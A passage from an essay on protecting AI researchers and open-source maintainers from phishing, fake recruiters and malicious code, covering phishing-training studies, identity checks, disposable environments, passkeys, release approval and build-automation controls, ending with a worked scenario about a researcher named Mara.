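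The maintainer became suspicious only because the code was in TypeScript, which made little sense for the job on offer, and so had Claude scan the files before running them. In hindsight there were earlier signs, such as an odd string of qualifications, a camera that stayed off and a meeting without a calendar invitation, but each has an innocent explanation. The maintainer admits that the attack might have worked with a Rust repository.

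### What phishing training achieves

Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues evaluated this practice at UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). The organisation randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups, and each employee received one simulated email a month for eight months. In four groups, people who clicked saw different kinds of training, while the control group saw an error page.

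The trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average, and the organisation's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference. The choice of lure mattered far more, since 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password and 30.8 per cent on one about holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once.

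One likely reason is that few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of failing later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Training did worse in an earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), in which a large company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. The training group clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the others. Some employees who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, which may have made them careless. Ho and colleagues also describe a smaller follow-up by the 2021 team, in which training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning of consequences for future failures.

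*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a 52 per cent fall in susceptibility at an organisation with more than 1,300 employees. But the whole workforce took part, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Because click rates vary so much between lures, the fall may only mean that the later emails were less tempting.

The closest setting to research is a large American university where 19,341 faculty and staff received simulated phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) found that recipients clicked on 12.5 per cent of the emails and reported 5.6 per cent. People who clicked once were more likely to click next time, but this effect largely disappeared after they saw training pages that urged them to report suspicious messages. Pages that marked up the clues in the email made the effect slightly stronger. Employers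 may therefore do better to teach people how to report phishing than how to spot clues.

None of these studies covers an AI developer, and *Phishing in Organizations* leaves open whether its results apply to software companies. Its simulated emails also resembled bulk phishing more than an invitation written for one person.

Reporting looks more promising than training. In that trial, employees who regularly used computers reported 22 per cent of the simulated emails, and about a tenth of reports arrived within five minutes. With an automated first check, security staff had to examine only about 1.5 real reports a day from a workforce of 21,000.

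Reporting protects a group better than an individual. If ten colleagues get the same email and each has a 22 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 92 per cent. At the university's reporting rate, that chance is 44 per cent. An attacker who writes to one person avoids this defence almost entirely.

### Confirming identity and hosting the call

Before acting on a risky request, a researcher can contact the supposed sender through a channel that the sender did not supply, such as a university directory or a colleague who knows the person. Asking around exposed the impersonation of Lynne Parker in TA419's campaign. A message to the real company's founder might also have exposed the impostor who deceived the maintainer of axios.

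To verify a message, the recipient has to ask the person named as its sender, "Did you write to me?" Checking that the person exists doesn't help if an impostor has copied a real profile. iTnews quotes Okta's Alex Tilley on job applicants who copy real profiles and change only the contact details. A reference call then confirms the real person's career without showing who applied.

Confirming identity through a second channel would not have stopped Jia Tan, who used an invented name and had no employer to call. Many honest newcomers are equally hard to confirm. Failing to confirm someone's identity is a reason to handle their files more carefully, but not to accuse them.

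In advice for the Rust Project, Harvey recommends setting up the call oneself on a familiar platform. This would have kept the Israeli professors away from fake meeting links and might have saved the axios maintainer from the fake update. Zorz calls controlling the terms of first contact the single most effective defence for developers, but that seems too strong. In the attack on the maintainer in Canada, the call was harmless and the malware came later.

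Hosting the call takes a researcher almost no extra effort. Some companies require their own meeting software, but a researcher can usually join those calls from a browser. A firmer rule is to install nothing and run no commands while a stranger waits. If the sound fails, they can talk by phone.

### Running unknown code

A disposable environment limits the damage when the identity check fails. It worked for Alejandro Caceres, who opened the North Korean operators' project in a virtual machine in 2021. It would also have contained the coding tests in Contagious Interview and the fake Qwen2 model on Hugging Face.

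An isolated environment protects only what is outside it. A researcher who signs in to GitHub from inside the environment, or connects it to a home folder full of keys, gives the attacker access to that account or those keys. Blocking internet access after installation makes theft harder. The environment would not have helped against TA419, which wanted researchers to sign in, or against malware that arrives through routine updates to the researcher's normal machine.

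Setting up an isolated machine to run a small program may take minutes. But machine-learning code often needs a graphics processor and a large dataset, and few researchers will set up a separate machine with both to check one chart. An employer can make this much easier by providing isolated machines that start with one command and are deleted automatically overnight.

Scanning the code before running it also helps. Claude found the malware in the Canadian case, but a scan can miss malware, and an agent with access to the researcher's own machine may run the code it is supposed to inspect. The scan should therefore happen in the disposable environment too.

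### Signing in, at work and at home

A passkey replaces the password with a secret key stored on the user's device or a hardware security key. The browser uses it only on the website where the user registered it. A page that relays a Microsoft sign-in has a different address, so the browser won't use the Microsoft passkey there, and the user has no password or code to type by mistake.

Passkeys would have defeated TA419's relay and the false Google pages sent to Israeli professors, as long as the accounts no longer accepted weaker login methods. Otherwise the attacker could still use a false page to ask for the password. Passkeys would also have protected crate owners against the phishing emails that Rust Blog reported in September 2025. According to Field Effect's *Phishing campaign targets Rust developers*, those emails got past Gmail's spam filter and reached several prominent maintainers,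 though it is unclear whether anyone entered a password.

Passkeys don't stop device-code phishing or malware that steals a session cookie after sign-in. Companies can switch off device-code sign-in for staff who don't need it, and everyone else can refuse to enter a code from a stranger.

The main drawback of passkeys is having to recover accounts when people lose devices. A help desk that restores access after one sympathetic phone call is an easier target than the passkey. But passkeys don't make it any harder to answer a student's email or work with someone abroad, so they probably give open research the most protection for the disruption they cause.

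Personal accounts need the same protection, since SweetSpecter emailed OpenAI staff at their personal addresses and recruiters use LinkedIn. An employer can buy hardware keys for staff to use at home and offer help with suspicious messages, without asking to read private mail. Keys would not stop malware like SweetSpecter's, which is another reason to block work sign-ins from personal computers.

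### Releases and build automation

Open-source projects can require two people to approve each release, so that one account can't publish alone. This would probably have stopped the malicious versions of axios and arrayref, which the attackers published from a single maintainer's account. The rule also has to cover changes to account settings, or an attacker can turn it off first.

Requiring a second person to approve each release might not have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor. The attacker, Jia Tan, was a trusted maintainer, and Lasse Collin, the obvious second approver, had little time to examine a release. It is also unclear whether the requirement would have helped Ultralytics, because its source code looked clean while its build automation added the malware.

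A project with one volunteer can't adopt the rule without finding another person, which is how Tan gained access to XZ. Emergency fixes also have to wait until a second person is available. Users can get some of the benefit by waiting before they install new releases. The malicious versions of arrayref and axios were online for a few hours at most, so a three-day wait would have avoided both. Urgent security fixes need an exception. The wait would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, which went undetected for a month longer than that.

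Build automation should run a stranger's code without secret keys and without permission to change anything a later release will use. This would have stopped the Ultralytics and TanStack attacks if the projects had also separated the stored files that automation reuses between builds. It is also the right defence against hackerbot-claw. Fixed Intel reports that hackerbot-claw hid its attacks on at least seven repositories, including some belonging to Microsoft and Datadog, behind trivial changes such as typo corrections.

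This control does nothing once an attacker has a maintainer's credentials, as happened with axios. It also slows some newcomers, because tests that need a key must wait for a maintainer's approval. Projects also need to recheck the settings after every change, or they may repeat Ultralytics' mistake.

### What institutions can do

Employers can publish how their recruiters make contact and give an address where anyone can confirm a recruiter's name. The Australian Public Service Commission did part of this after criminals used its job site's logo, announcing that the site never offers employment through instant messages. An AI company could add that it never asks candidates to run code on their own computers. This doesn't help against an invented start-up, which can publish similar assurances.

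Companies also need to hear about mistakes quickly. In *Phishing in Organizations*, only 6 per cent of untrained employees who fell for a simulated email reported it immediately. An employee who ran malware during a secret job interview has even more reason to hesitate to report it. Besides promising not to tell managers, the company could use a report form that covers what ran, on which machine and when, but not why.

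OpenAI learned about SweetSpecter from another organisation, which is good evidence for sharing warnings between companies, but it is difficult to keep those warnings useful. Harvey (2026), in *crates.io*, announced that Rust's package registry would stop publishing a blog post about every malicious package, because most packages had no evidence of real use and the posts were creating "noise, rather than signal". The registry still issues an advisory for each one, and adds a post when people are using the package.

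AI developers could divide their warnings in a similar way. Security systems can exchange long lists of malicious addresses and files, while people receive only the few warnings that call for action. Sharing the names of suspicious individuals is riskier. Tilley warned that blacklists built from data like Okta's could expose employers to legal liability, and a researcher listed by mistake might stop getting interviews and never learn why.

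### Who bears the costs

A company can pay for isolated machines and a second reviewer, but a volunteer has to give up free time. Funding helps volunteers by paying for someone to share the work. The Rust Foundation's new security engineer, for example, will work full-time for six months, handling incoming reports and helping maintainers develop fixes. Reports will presumably keep coming after that, but extending the role depends partly on funding.

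The harm to collaboration is harder to measure, because nobody records a joint paper that never began. A well-known professor can pass an identity check in minutes, but a student at an unfamiliar university may have no one to vouch for them and may take a request for proof as a polite refusal. If researchers respond to the threat by working only with friends of friends, the people with the fewest contacts will lose the most opportunities to collaborate.

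Nationality is a particularly bad way to screen contacts. Wired-Gov's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026) summarises a warning from American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies that Chinese intelligence officers pose as recruiters for cover companies outside China. The false investor in the Canadian case had a German accent and a supposed fund in Singapore. Attackers can choose a persona's nationality, so suspicion based on nationality falls mostly on genuine researchers.

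Suspicion based on nationality or ethnicity can also do lasting harm. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme of espionage and research-fraud prosecutions, in 2022, after critics said it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. A rule that every unknown repository must be opened in a disposable environment applies equally to all senders, wherever they are from.

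### Should frontier developers be less open?

Supporters of tighter limits at the leading AI developers argue that ideas leave a company easily, and that a company can't undo the leak of a method the way it can replace a stolen password. If fewer employees know the method and fewer talk to strangers, an intelligence service has fewer people to approach and fewer chances to succeed.

Opponents reply that science depends on outsiders being able to check results. Safety research especially needs this, because a developer has an interest in believing its own model is safe. University researchers who find a flaw may have to write to the company as strangers, and a company that ignores strangers will miss their reports. Andres Freund, who found the XZ backdoor, was such an outsider.

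Part of this disagreement comes from treating publication and contact with outsiders as the same thing. A company can keep a method secret and still let its researchers attend conferences, review papers and answer emails. But secrecy makes everyone who knows the method a more valuable target, because attackers don't need to trick anyone into revealing a published method.

The reported attacks are mostly evidence for controls on code, sign-ins and releases, which don't restrict ordinary scientific contact. They are much weaker evidence for telling staff to avoid strangers. Secrecy about a few unpublished methods may still be worthwhile at companies whose work states are trying to copy. That depends on how dangerous the methods would be in other hands and how long a rival would need to rediscover them, which can't be answered from phishing studies.

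### A proposed paper and a repository

Suppose Mara, the AI company researcher from the earlier example, gets an email from a "Dr Weller" proposing a joint paper on a problem she has written about. Her address is public and the email contains nothing harmful. She can reply without checking anything, since he has not yet asked for anything risky.

Weller suggests a call. Mara sends the link herself so he can't direct her to a fake meeting page. Before the call, she works out which parts of her work are already public, and she discusses only those. Weller is knowledgeable and pleasant, but that proves little. No technical control would stop her from explaining an unpublished method to him.

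A week later he sends Mara a repository and asks her to reproduce a chart. Mara then makes two checks. First, she looks for Weller's address in his university's directory and writes to ask whether he contacted her. If the real Weller has never heard of the project, she stops and reports the approach. If she gets no answer, or Weller is an independent researcher, she still doesn't know whether the sender is honest.

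She therefore opens the repository in one of her company's disposable environments, which has a GPU but no credentials, so a trojan in the code would have nothing to steal. She copies the numbers she needs into her notes by hand and lets the environment delete itself. She does this even if the real Weller has confirmed his identity, because someone may have tampered with his code without his knowledge.

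Weller then shares more results through a link that asks her to sign in. Her passkey does not work there, so she closes the page and asks him to send the results as plain text. If he also proposes a change to her company's open-source library, build automation tests it without access to any keys, and two people have to approve the next release.

Perhaps Mara is tired and runs the repository on her laptop instead. She calls the security team at once. They disconnect the laptop, end her active sessions and replace her credentials from another machine. They also warn colleagues who may have heard from Weller.

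If Weller is genuine, the checks have delayed him by perhaps a day, and he may find them a little fussy. Mara can truthfully tell him that she checks everyone's code the same way.
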